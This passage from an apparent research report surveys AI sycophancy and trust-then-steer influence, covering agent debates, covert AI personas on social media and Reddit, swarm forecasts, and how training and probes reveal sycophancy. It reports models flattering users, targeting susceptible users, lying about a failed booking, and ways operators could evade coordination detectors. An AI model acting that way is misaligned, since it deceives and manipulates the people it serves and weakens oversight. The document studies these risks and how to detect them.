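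The table shows results for debates without a judge. A "failed disagreement" is a debate in which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, but they did not all end up with the right answer.

| Agents | Accuracy, academic | Accuracy, common sense | Failed disagreements (academic / common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen | 66.5% | 85.5% | – |
| Two Qwen | 66.6% | 83.6% | 63% / 82% |
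| One Qwen, one Llama | 65.8% | 81.0% | 55% / 80% |
| Three Qwen | 72.1% | 85.6% | 32% / 43% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 73.0% | 85.9% | 27% / 43% |

Two-agent debates were no more accurate than a single Qwen agent on academic questions, and less accurate on common-sense ones. Groups of three did clearly better on academic questions, so the paper's general claim that sycophancy makes debates less accurate than a single agent is too strong. The failure rates also include debates where one agent kept the right answer and the others never accepted it, which is closer to stubbornness than sycophancy. Adding a judge raised the two-agent debates' accuracy on academic questions to 71% or 72%.

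Yao and colleagues then instructed agents to be more or less agreeable, on a scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Without a judge, groups of only peacemakers did worst and mixed groups did best. This is causal evidence that agreeableness affects a group's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the peacemakers or the troublemakers got their way. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) summarises earlier work by Wynn and colleagues, in which debate could lower accuracy over time even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because agents gave up right answers under peer pressure.

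In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) call it informational conformity when an agent adopts a majority answer that is better than its own, and harmful conformity when the majority answer is worse. They had groups of three agents discuss a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, and compared these discussions with 500 human group chats about the same kind of puzzle. The agents followed majorities more often than people did, settled on an answer earlier, and were less likely to mention an idea that only one of them had started with.

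The share of agents that started with the right answer but ended with a wrong one depended heavily on the model. It was 79% in groups of Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, and 12% in groups of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Among people, it was 20%. When exactly one of three agents started out right, about half the groups finished with a lower average score than that agent had at the start. Human groups did no better in that situation, but few of them started that way.

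A correct minority view usually survived only if an agent restated it early in the discussion. That counts against applying Hollander's order, in which a member agrees first and objects later, to groups like these, because the others might settle before the objection comes. But the researchers didn't test an agent that did this. They also chose small models because groups of GPT-5 reached 98% accuracy, which left little room for discussion to matter. Stronger models may rarely drop a right answer to an easy puzzle, but a choice between suppliers may not have a right answer that they can recognise.

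Agreement can mislead a group even when no agent intends it to. Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of being right about whether Halden can deliver by March. If they judge independently and vote, the majority is right 78% of the time. If the second and third agents just agree with the first, the group is always unanimous but is right only 70% of the time. When three independent agents all give the same answer, they are right 93% of the time. If Owen assumes the three judged independently, he will be far too confident in their answer.

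These agents meet the condition of excess, but they are not steering anyone, and their agreement serves no later aim. An agent that conforms gives up its own view, along with any influence it might have had. Recording each agent's private answer before the discussion would help distinguish conformity from strategic agreement, because an agent following the strategy eventually argues for its own answer instead of adopting someone else's. Conformity could still be useful to an operator, who might need to control only the agent that speaks first.

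### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Researchers can use it to observe how large numbers of agents treat one another outside an experiment.

In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed data from roughly the first week. The agents wrote 496,921 comments on posts but only 19,580 replies to comments, or about four replies for every 100 comments. Only 13% of the connections between agents went both ways. Upvotes outnumbered downvotes by 305 to one, yet about 65% of posts were neutral in tone. Warmth appeared mostly in greetings, introductions and posts about helping people.

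The most prominent agents were not especially warm. The researchers ranked agents by how many others responded to them, giving more weight to responses from prominent agents. The top agent presented itself as a guide to the platform, and the second offered a tool for connecting to it. The researchers conclude that agents gained standing by being useful.

Agents don't seem to have needed to pay attention to others to become prominent either, since two of the ten most prominent had each responded to only two others. But prominence here means receiving comments, and an agent can receive many comments without changing what anybody does.

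In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found no sign that agents changed what they wrote in response to one another, a pattern they call "interaction without influence". They split each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of ten and found that the next block was no closer in content to the posts that had scored well than to those that had scored badly. Shuffling the scores at random gave much the same results. Agents also did not start writing more like the posts they had commented on. Which agents had the most influence in the network changed from day to day.

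Flattering an agent may be a waste of effort if approval doesn't change what it writes. But the researchers compared the content and wording of posts, so they could have missed an agent that changed its mind on one question while still writing about the same subjects. An upvote is also a weaker signal than telling an agent it is right, and an agent that never looked at its scores could not have responded to them.

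All these findings depend on who wrote the posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. Journalists found that people could also post directly as any agent. Li tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent left to itself typically becomes active on a schedule, every four hours or more, so its posts should be fairly evenly spaced. A person telling it to post would disrupt that pattern.

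Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts to judge, 37% had irregular timing that suggested human prompting, 27% had regular timing that suggested autonomy, and the rest were in between. Timing is indirect evidence, since an agent could post irregularly for technical reasons. But after a 44-hour outage, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 88% of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, as one would expect if people were closely involved with them.

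This makes both the warmth and the indifference hard to interpret. An agent may have posted a cheerful greeting because its owner told it to, and an agent that ignored its upvotes may have been following a script. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data. If they wrote the same share in the earlier count, leaving them out would raise the number of replies per 100 comments only from about four to about six, so a few spammers wouldn't fully explain the lack of conversation. Human direction is a more serious problem for any claim about why an agent became popular, because the agent's owner may have written its best posts or promoted it elsewhere.

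Researchers could get around this by putting their own agents on such a site and running a test that hasn't been done with people either. Their agents would spend weeks agreeing with some of the site's agents and staying neutral toward others, then make the same request of both groups. Choosing at random which agents to agree with would spread the human-directed accounts roughly evenly between the groups.

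## Have covert campaigns gained trust this way?

Covert campaigns on social media have gained followers by posing as like-minded people, but there is little evidence that this changed opinions or votes. The best-documented campaign predates modern chatbots. From 2015 to 2017, employees of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian state, pretended to be Americans on Twitter. They agreed with whole audiences by posting what those audiences already believed, whereas the bakery's assistant agrees with one person at a time.

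### Making friends on Twitter

In August 2019, the account @IamTyraJackson posted two pictures of the retired American football player Warrick Dunn and described his charity work building houses for single mothers. The tweet got almost 290,000 likes, while President Trump's typical tweet at the time got about 100,000. That November, Warren and Linvill, who study disinformation at Clemson University, wrote in Rolling Stone that they believed the IRA's successors ran the account and used the heart-warming tweet as a "Trojan horse" to gain followers. The account and related ones also posted about racism and sexual violence, and dozens of their tweets attacked Joe Biden, then a moderate candidate for the Democratic nomination.

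This looks a lot like influence through agreement. The accounts built goodwill on the left, then tried to turn people there against a politician many of them might have supported. But the researchers inferred the link to Russia from how the accounts behaved. The likes also show only that people enjoyed a story about Warrick Dunn. Many may never have noticed who posted it, let alone read what the account wrote about Biden.

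Twitter identified the earlier IRA accounts, so their origin is more certain. Linvill and Warren (2020), in *Engaging with others*, found that these accounts went through a regular life cycle. New accounts often replied to prominent people in the communities they were meant to join. For months, they then posted their own material and other people's tweets in roughly equal amounts while gaining followers. In autumn 2016, shortly before the presidential election, retweets of accounts outside the IRA jumped to over 90% of their output. The IRA amplified more than 100,000 outside accounts this way, most of them small and in agreement with the persona that retweeted them.

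These accounts found real people who were already saying what the IRA wanted and amplified them, whereas Hollander's theory would suggest that the accounts would end by contradicting the people they had befriended. Sharing someone's tweet from a popular account is also a way of affirming them, though the study didn't measure how those people felt about it.

Other users mostly responded warmly to the IRA accounts. In *Talking to Trolls*, Linvill, Warren and Moore (2021) read 5,000 tweets that mentioned these accounts in the month before the 2016 election. Of those they could classify, about 76% supported the account's views and 14% attacked them. Ordinary political tweets that mentioned somebody were about as supportive. Using a statistical model on a larger set of tweets, the researchers estimated support at 70% for right-wing personas, 67% for left-wing ones and 68% for ordinary political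 tweets. The personas seem to have passed as normal members of their communities, but not especially popular ones.

On days when a right-wing persona got more support than usual, its follower count tended to grow 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points faster, and it got about 40% more retweets. There was no significant link for left-wing personas. Linvill and colleagues stress that their estimates are not causal, and a popular tweet could easily have produced both the support and the followers. A supportive reply also shows that someone shares an account's opinion, which isn't quite the same as trusting the account.

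### Did it change opinions or votes?

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and checked which posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency had appeared in their feeds (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, 2023). They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes or votes. The estimated effect of exposure on support for Trump, compared with no exposure, was −0.18 percentage points (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78).

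In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to IRA posts. Strong Republicans, most of whom presumably supported Trump already, saw about nine times as many IRA posts as Democrats or independents did.

This is good evidence against a large effect on the election through Twitter. It is much weaker evidence about whether befriending people works, because most users had no relationship with the personas. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures came from retweets by ordinary accounts that people followed. If trust played a part, it was mostly trust in whoever shared the post. The study also provides little evidence about left-wing personas like Tyra, since few Democrats saw many IRA posts.

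The statistical bounds on attitudes are also fairly loose. Eady and colleagues estimated effects of around 0.05 standard deviations and could rule out effects above 0.2 for all but one of 18 measures. An effect of 0.2 would be more than half that of the single open conversation that Velez and colleagues tested.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, came closer to studying a relationship. They looked at people who had interacted with IRA accounts, for example by following them or liking their tweets, but they also counted people whose friends had mentioned an IRA account. In surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October and November 2017, they found no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour.

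The main analysis included only 44 people who first interacted with an IRA account between the surveys. With so few people, a simple comparison of averages would have a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations. But broader definitions that included more people gave the same result. The people most likely to interact with the accounts already followed mainly politicians and commentators from their own side, so they may have had little room to become more partisan.

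One piece of evidence points the other way. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper in which users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after IRA accounts contacted them. That finding is also correlational, and it doesn't show that the users changed their minds.

Bail and colleagues also found no sign that interacting with the IRA accounts increased polarisation. This matters because the IRA may have wanted to keep people angry and committed rather than convert them. Agreement would suit that aim, just as the more sycophantic chatbot in the decision experiment left people's leanings unchanged. Testing whether trust leads to influence would require comparing people who trusted a persona with people who saw the same posts from a stranger, and none of these studies did this.

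### Personas run by AI

AI companies can often tell what a campaign is for because they can read what its operators ask their models to do. Purpose is the hardest condition to establish in the bakery example. But the companies can't see what readers thought of the output.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political leanings. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided whether each should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. According to Candid.Technology, the personas were supposed to respond with humour or sarcasm when accused of being bots.

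Anthropic reports that the operation engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. That figure measures activity more than success, because liking a stranger's post counts as engagement even if nobody notices. None of the content went viral. The operator seemed to prefer long-term engagement and moderate political views, which would fit an attempt to earn trust or an attempt to avoid being banned. The likes are also ambiguous, since they might have been meant to please a post's author or just to show the post to more people.

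In *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), a case study from its *June 2026 Threat Report*, OpenAI describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their users wrote prompts in Chinese asking for social media posts that criticised American data centres, and posed as Americans from various backgrounds on several platforms. Inventing a range of ordinary people is a way to start faking a consensus, but it doesn't show that anyone came to trust those people or agreed with them as a result.

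Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among seven kinds of misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and state propaganda institutions among those responsible. The company says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. All such reports also leave out campaigns that nobody caught, which may include the ones best at making friends. So although the reports are good evidence that operators try to run friendly personas, they don't reliably measure how well this works.

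### Undisclosed AI on a debate forum

One covert deployment left a complete record of what the AI wrote. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView without telling its users. People on this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Reddit's chief legal officer called the deployment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts.

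For each post, the researchers' system generated 16 replies, and a language model picked the best one. Some replies were tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from the person's earlier posts.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that 33 of these accounts left behind. They used a language model to label each comment for positive alignment (conceding a point, agreeing in part or acknowledging a reasonable concern) and negative alignment (disagreeing, correcting or rejecting a premise). Positive alignment appeared in 72.6% of comments and negative alignment in 93.3%, so at least 65.9% must have contained both, and at most 6.7% can have contained only positive alignment.

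Many of these comments could have been small examples of agreeing first and steering later, such as "you're right about the cost, but". The published figures don't show whether the agreement came first, or whether comments with a concession persuaded more people. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, but Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the deltas for different kinds of comment.

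The accounts were more adversarial than people usually are on the forum, where earlier research found positive and negative alignment about equally common in human comments. But those comments came from different threads, so the topics may have differed. The alignment labels are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked a sample of their cognitive-bias labels by hand, but relied on earlier validation of the same scheme for alignment. In one published example of positive alignment, an account tells the reader that size "isn't the real issue" for American public transport, which sounds more like a correction.

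A forum that rewards counter-argument is a poor place to look for a strategy of agreement. People who post there ask for disagreement, and a reply that only says "you're right" can't earn a delta. A system that selects the most persuasive reply will therefore select arguments there, though it might choose differently in a support group or a bakery's chat. The 93.3% figure thus reflects the forum as well as the AI.

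The accounts also had almost no time to build trust. They posted 1,532 comments across 1,515 threads, so they nearly always commented only once in a thread. In the romance-scam experiment, by contrast, the AI had a week with each volunteer.

They did try to gain trust another way, by claiming to be somebody worth listening to. In 43% of comments, the AI claimed a demographic, professional or personal identity. Community members objected particularly to invented professional credentials and personal trauma. An account that claims to be a trauma counsellor and disagrees with a poster may seem more credible than one that flatters them. If so, a covert persona may not need to agree with people to gain their trust.

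### The forecast of AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect future campaigns to be more patient. In their forecast, an operator runs thousands of AI personas that join online communities, win followers with messages suited to each community's beliefs, and stay for a long time. The personas can then create a synthetic consensus, the appearance that many independent people agree.

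Priya might encounter this on a small scale in an online forum for bakery owners. Over several months, eight regulars congratulate her on a new shop and sympathise about the price of flour. When she asks about packaging, all eight recommend Halden. If one operator runs all eight accounts, she has heard only one opinion, but she may tell Owen that other bakers recommend Halden.

The forecast is based on arguments and related research, not on observations of a working swarm. Schroeder and colleagues call its predicted harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. An earlier version, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), suggested that swarms could create the illusion of majority agreement "within days", a timescale the published paper leaves out. According to the university press release *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (UBC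 Science, 2026), full-scale swarms "remain theoretical", and one of the researchers says they are "not predicting outcomes".

The service that Anthropic caught in 2025 already had several features of a swarm as the paper defines it.

| Part of the definition | The service Anthropic described |
|---|---|
| Keeps persistent identities and memory | Each persona kept a consistent political character |
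| Coordinates towards shared goals while varying its tone | Personas served each client's political aims |
| Adapts in real time to how people react | Partly: Claude chose responses to particular posts |
| Needs little human oversight | Partly: Anthropic calls such systems semi-autonomous |
| Can work across platforms | It used Twitter/X and Facebook |

The campaign Anthropic described was much smaller than the one forecast, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the campaign's personas gained people's trust and then staged a consensus.

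Later evidence on whether AI can run such a campaign by itself is mixed. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an unofficial summary of tests that Anthropic ran on its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model was more capable than earlier ones but still needed substantial human direction for most steps and couldn't manage a network of personas effectively on its own. The fully trained model refused the task from the start. But AI can save an operator a lot of labour without being fully autonomous, and newer models may need less help.

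Schroeder and colleagues know that the IRA's campaign had no detectable effect on opinions, but they argue that human labour limited how much the IRA could post and how quickly it could learn from its mistakes, and that AI removes those limits. This is plausible for the number and quality of posts. The laboratory experiments with several agents also suggest that AI personas can earn trust and that using more of them adds pressure.

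But some of the IRA's problems had little to do with labour. Its posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them, and those people saw far more posts from news organisations and politicians. A swarm that joins like-minded communities could easily have the same audience. The covert assistant that Velez and colleagues tested also did little to change opinions, though it acted alone. An experiment with many personas would be a fairer test of the forecast, but running it without people's consent would repeat what went wrong on Reddit.

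### Looking for coordination

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordination between accounts instead of judging whether posts are true. Coordination detectors flag accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent.

Suppose a site has 1,000 new posts a day, and two accounts each like 20 of them. If both choose at random, they will like five or more of the same posts about once in 40,000 days. A pair that does this every day is almost certainly connected.

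But members of the same community don't choose what to like at random from the whole site. If two bakers each like 20 of the same 100 baking posts a day, they will share five or more likes on 36% of days. A persona that agrees with its community will look just as ordinary. To find it, a detector has to compare it with other bakers rather than with the whole site, and any remaining differences will be much smaller. Operators can shrink them further by giving each persona its own posting times, vocabulary and interests.

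Detectors that analyze text have even less evidence to use. A real friend would also write "Congratulations on the new shop!", and a like has no text at all. A long argument might contain signs that a language model wrote it, but a short, kind comment contains very few. Filters for misinformation and harassment aren't designed to catch friendly messages, which are neither false nor abusive. No study appears to have tested detectors on friendly comments in particular, so it is unknown how much harder they are to catch.

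The personas may be easiest to detect when they stop making small talk, because they don't need to coordinate until the operator wants them all to recommend Halden. The 2025 version of the swarm paper suggests software that flags groups of accounts whose subjects or sentiments shift together. Such software might have flagged the IRA's accounts on 6 October 2016, when its left-wing and right-wing personas both began tweeting much more, and almost entirely retweeting outsiders. Linvill and Warren suggest that the regimented life cycle of such accounts could help identify them, since real people rarely use social media so methodically.

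However, real people sometimes all start talking about the same thing, such as after a scandal or during a protest, and a detector that is too sensitive would flag them too. Operators could also spread the change over several weeks, or train their personas to imitate the patterns of a genuine movement. This kind of detection also comes late, because the accounts have already befriended people by the time they start pushing the same message.

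Checking who is behind an account avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on what the account writes. If the bakers' forum required proof that each member was a different person, one operator would find it harder to run eight accounts. Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger checks of this kind, including ones that let verified people post anonymously. They also point out that millions of people have no identity documents, that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that dissidents may be in danger if anyone can trace their posts.

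Neither approach would do much to stop a single persona that builds trust slowly. One account that befriends Priya for months and then recommends Halden has no other accounts to coordinate with, and a real person earning a commission could pass any identity check.

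## Can training produce this strategy, and how could it be detected there?

Training can make a model too agreeable, and in simulations it has taught models to single out the users easiest to manipulate. But no published experiment seems to have trained a model to earn trust over many turns and then use it, so nobody knows whether ordinary training would produce the whole strategy. Developers can look for the strategy more easily than the bakery's staff can, because they can rerun one conversation hundreds of times, change who holds the vote, and examine the model's internals.

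### How people's preferences reward agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In the third stage, people or AI judges compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses these comparisons, called preference data, to train the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. Often the developer first trains a second model, the preference model, to predict the judgments, and uses its scores as the reward.

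Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined what such judgments reward. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset for 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's views. They then fitted this model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that people seem to give that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

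Even a preference that small can matter a lot after training. If agreeing raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%, the reward difference is ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. In the standard formula for this kind of training, the odds that the model agrees are multiplied by exp(0.24/β), where β is how strongly the developer ties the model to its earlier behaviour. A model that used to agree half the time will then agree 62% of the time when β is 0.5, and 92% of the time when β is 0.1. In practice, agreeing with a false claim also lowers the model's reward for truthfulness, so the net effect could be more agreement or less.

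The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more sycophantic in some ways, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so Sharma and colleagues suspected that earlier training stages also contributed.

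### Judges and user profiles

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by researchers at Meta, traces sycophancy to several possible sources and separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from five countries.

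The gap was often largest where the user was right, which weakens the idea that people simply reward flattery. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the result depends heavily on whom the developer asks and how. *From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that a dataset full of users who are right could still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

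AI judges can also reward sycophancy. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour it. They asked Claude Opus to write a grading guide for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

A small Llama model trained on these guides for 1,000 steps agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the guides emphasised the opposite values. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at the end. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions, so the experiment shows that training on a well-meant grading guide can produce sycophancy, but not that it usually does.

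The largest effect came from what models learn about a user after training. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

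Models already adjust their agreement to the person, which is one form of excess. These invented users had no vote or anything else useful to a model, so the adjustment doesn't require a plan.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

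According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

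Changing the weights of the training signals can make training favour flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores an honest correction 2 points above a flattering answer, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the correction scores 1 point higher overall. If each has 50%, the flattering answer scores half a point higher. The model's behaviour could therefore change quite suddenly even though neither signal has changed.

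OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy because users may like a model that flatters them. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

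The episode is good evidence that user feedback can contribute to excessive agreement in a widely used product. Neither account reports that GPT-4o used the resulting goodwill to steer people towards a goal of its own.

### Models that targeted susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) came closer to the strategy in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Susceptible users gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them, while the others preferred sound advice.

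Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions often implied that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such obvious clues.

In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. If they did it, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks in its first message, which made users more likely to go ahead.

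This nearly meets the definition's purpose condition for a system that doesn't plan, because training reinforced an early message for what it led the user to do later. But the first message persuaded the user directly instead of building goodwill for a later request. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, but training became too unstable for longer conversations to produce much more harm. Better training methods could fix that instability.

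The users were also language models, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. Real feedback may be harder to exploit, although the 2% result suggests that only a small minority of users would need to give exploitable feedback. Paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about them, whereas the bakery's assistant has a good deal of information about Priya and Daniel after two weeks.

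### Why a sycophancy score is not enough

Williams and colleagues' models often scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity after training on exploitable feedback as they had before. When only 2% of users were susceptible, their scores did not change at all. If a model encourages every susceptible user and nobody else, 98% of its conversations will look fine. A standard test may not contain any of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

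The strategy depends on whom a model agrees with, when it does so, and what follows, so an overall rate of endorsing false claims can miss it. Suppose half the false claims in a test come from people whose votes will decide a matter. An assistant that endorses 38% of their claims and 26% of everyone else's gets the same overall score as one that endorses 32% of each group's. The score also can't show whether an endorsement came before a recommendation or after the vote, when it could no longer influence anyone.

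### Auditing the preference data

A developer can check what its data rewards before training on it, as both Sharma and colleagues and the Meta researchers did. If someone first judges whether the users' claims are true, an audit can find topics or kinds of user for which raters prefer unwarranted agreement. The developer can then remove or rebalance those examples.

But training data can make a model sycophantic even when little of it looks sycophantic. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) discusses OLMo 3, an open model whose sycophancy rose during preference training. AI judges and detectors found very little sycophancy in the data, and removing 30,000 answer pairs flagged by a detector reduced the model's sycophancy only slightly. One hypothesis is that the model learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred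 answer is usually a little more accommodating, the model could learn to accommodate people even if no single answer looks sycophantic.

A model trained on filtered data can also learn subtler harmful behaviour. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, a chatbot learned to say that a failed travel booking had succeeded. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests.

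An audit of single answers would miss a reward that arrives days later. To find out whether endorsing a group member on Monday helps an AI win that person's vote on Friday, auditors would need whole conversations and the outcome of each vote. No published audit seems to have used such data.

### Comparing checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can test when a behaviour appeared. *Don't Blame The Preferences* did this for three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model chose the user's side on questions of opinion with two possible answers.

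| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Most of the agreement was there before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that, across three kinds of test, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo's largest increase on opinions came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can verify. These results are a strong reason not to blame raters alone. But the models tested are small, and their training may differ a lot from GPT-4o's, which used ratings from live users.

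Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 training checkpoints from 30 open models. They gave each checkpoint a moral question and inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it. The user then disagreed, asked whether the model was sure, or made a neutral remark. The neutral remark served as a control because models sometimes change their verdict without any pressure.

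Most models already gave in to users before the later stages of training, and those stages made them do so somewhat more or less often. But the questions on which they gave in changed a great deal, and the final pattern formed mostly during fine-tuning and preference training. Models trained differently from the same starting point gave in on different questions. When predicting which questions Tülu 3 8B gave in on, using its own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a related model removed only 19%.

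A developer looking for the strategy should therefore compare a model's answers to each question with those of its earlier checkpoints. The comparison should also cover different speakers, which Huang and Cai didn't test. Even then, the comparison would show when a model began to favour people with a deciding vote, but not why.

### Simulating long group conversations

The closest published test is in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025). In five-turn dialogues, Hong, Byun and colleagues told models to defend a position while one simulated user kept disagreeing without giving reasons. They recorded when each model first gave way and how often it changed sides.

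In conversations where Qwen2.5 7B first took the assigned position, it kept that position in 71% of its second replies before instruction training, but in only 15% afterwards. For the larger Qwen2.5 72B, the figure rose from 89% to 100%. So the same kind of training can come with more yielding in a small model and less in a large one. The test measures only whether the model keeps its position, not whether it later takes advantage of the user's goodwill.

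A test for the strategy would need several simulated employees, a long conversation and a decision at the end. Testers could count how often the assistant endorsed each person before and after its recommendation, and check whether it contradicted itself in private messages. This is only a proposal, and it could show what an assistant does, but not whether real employees would trust it or vote differently. A short simulation would also miss an assistant that waits two weeks. A compliant style may also help a model hide its aims, as He and colleagues suggest from their Werewolf games.

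### Reading internal activations

Researchers can also look for sycophancy in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A common method is to average the activations for sycophantic replies, subtract the average for other replies, and treat the result as a direction:

v = average(h for sycophantic replies) − average(h for other replies)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model. A new reply scores highly if its activations point in the direction v. Researchers at Anthropic call directions for character traits "persona vectors". A developer could track these scores from one checkpoint to the next or use them to rate training data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* used them to rate training data, and for all three models the four highest-scoring datasets contained example answers rather than preferences.

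Detectors of this kind work well on material similar to their training data. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), detectors at 11 layers of Llama 3.1 8B distinguished sycophantic, neutral and disagreeing replies with 94.5% to 97.3% accuracy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports similarly good results for facts and opinions in two models.

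Sycophancy detectors are less accurate on unfamiliar material. The best detector in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked a sycophantic reply above an honest one 97.6% of the time on data like its training examples, but at best 87.9% of the time on mathematics. A detector has to consider both what the reply says and whether the user was right.

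False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose 2% of an assistant's messages are strategic endorsements, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the other messages. Only about 28% of the flagged messages would be strategic endorsements.

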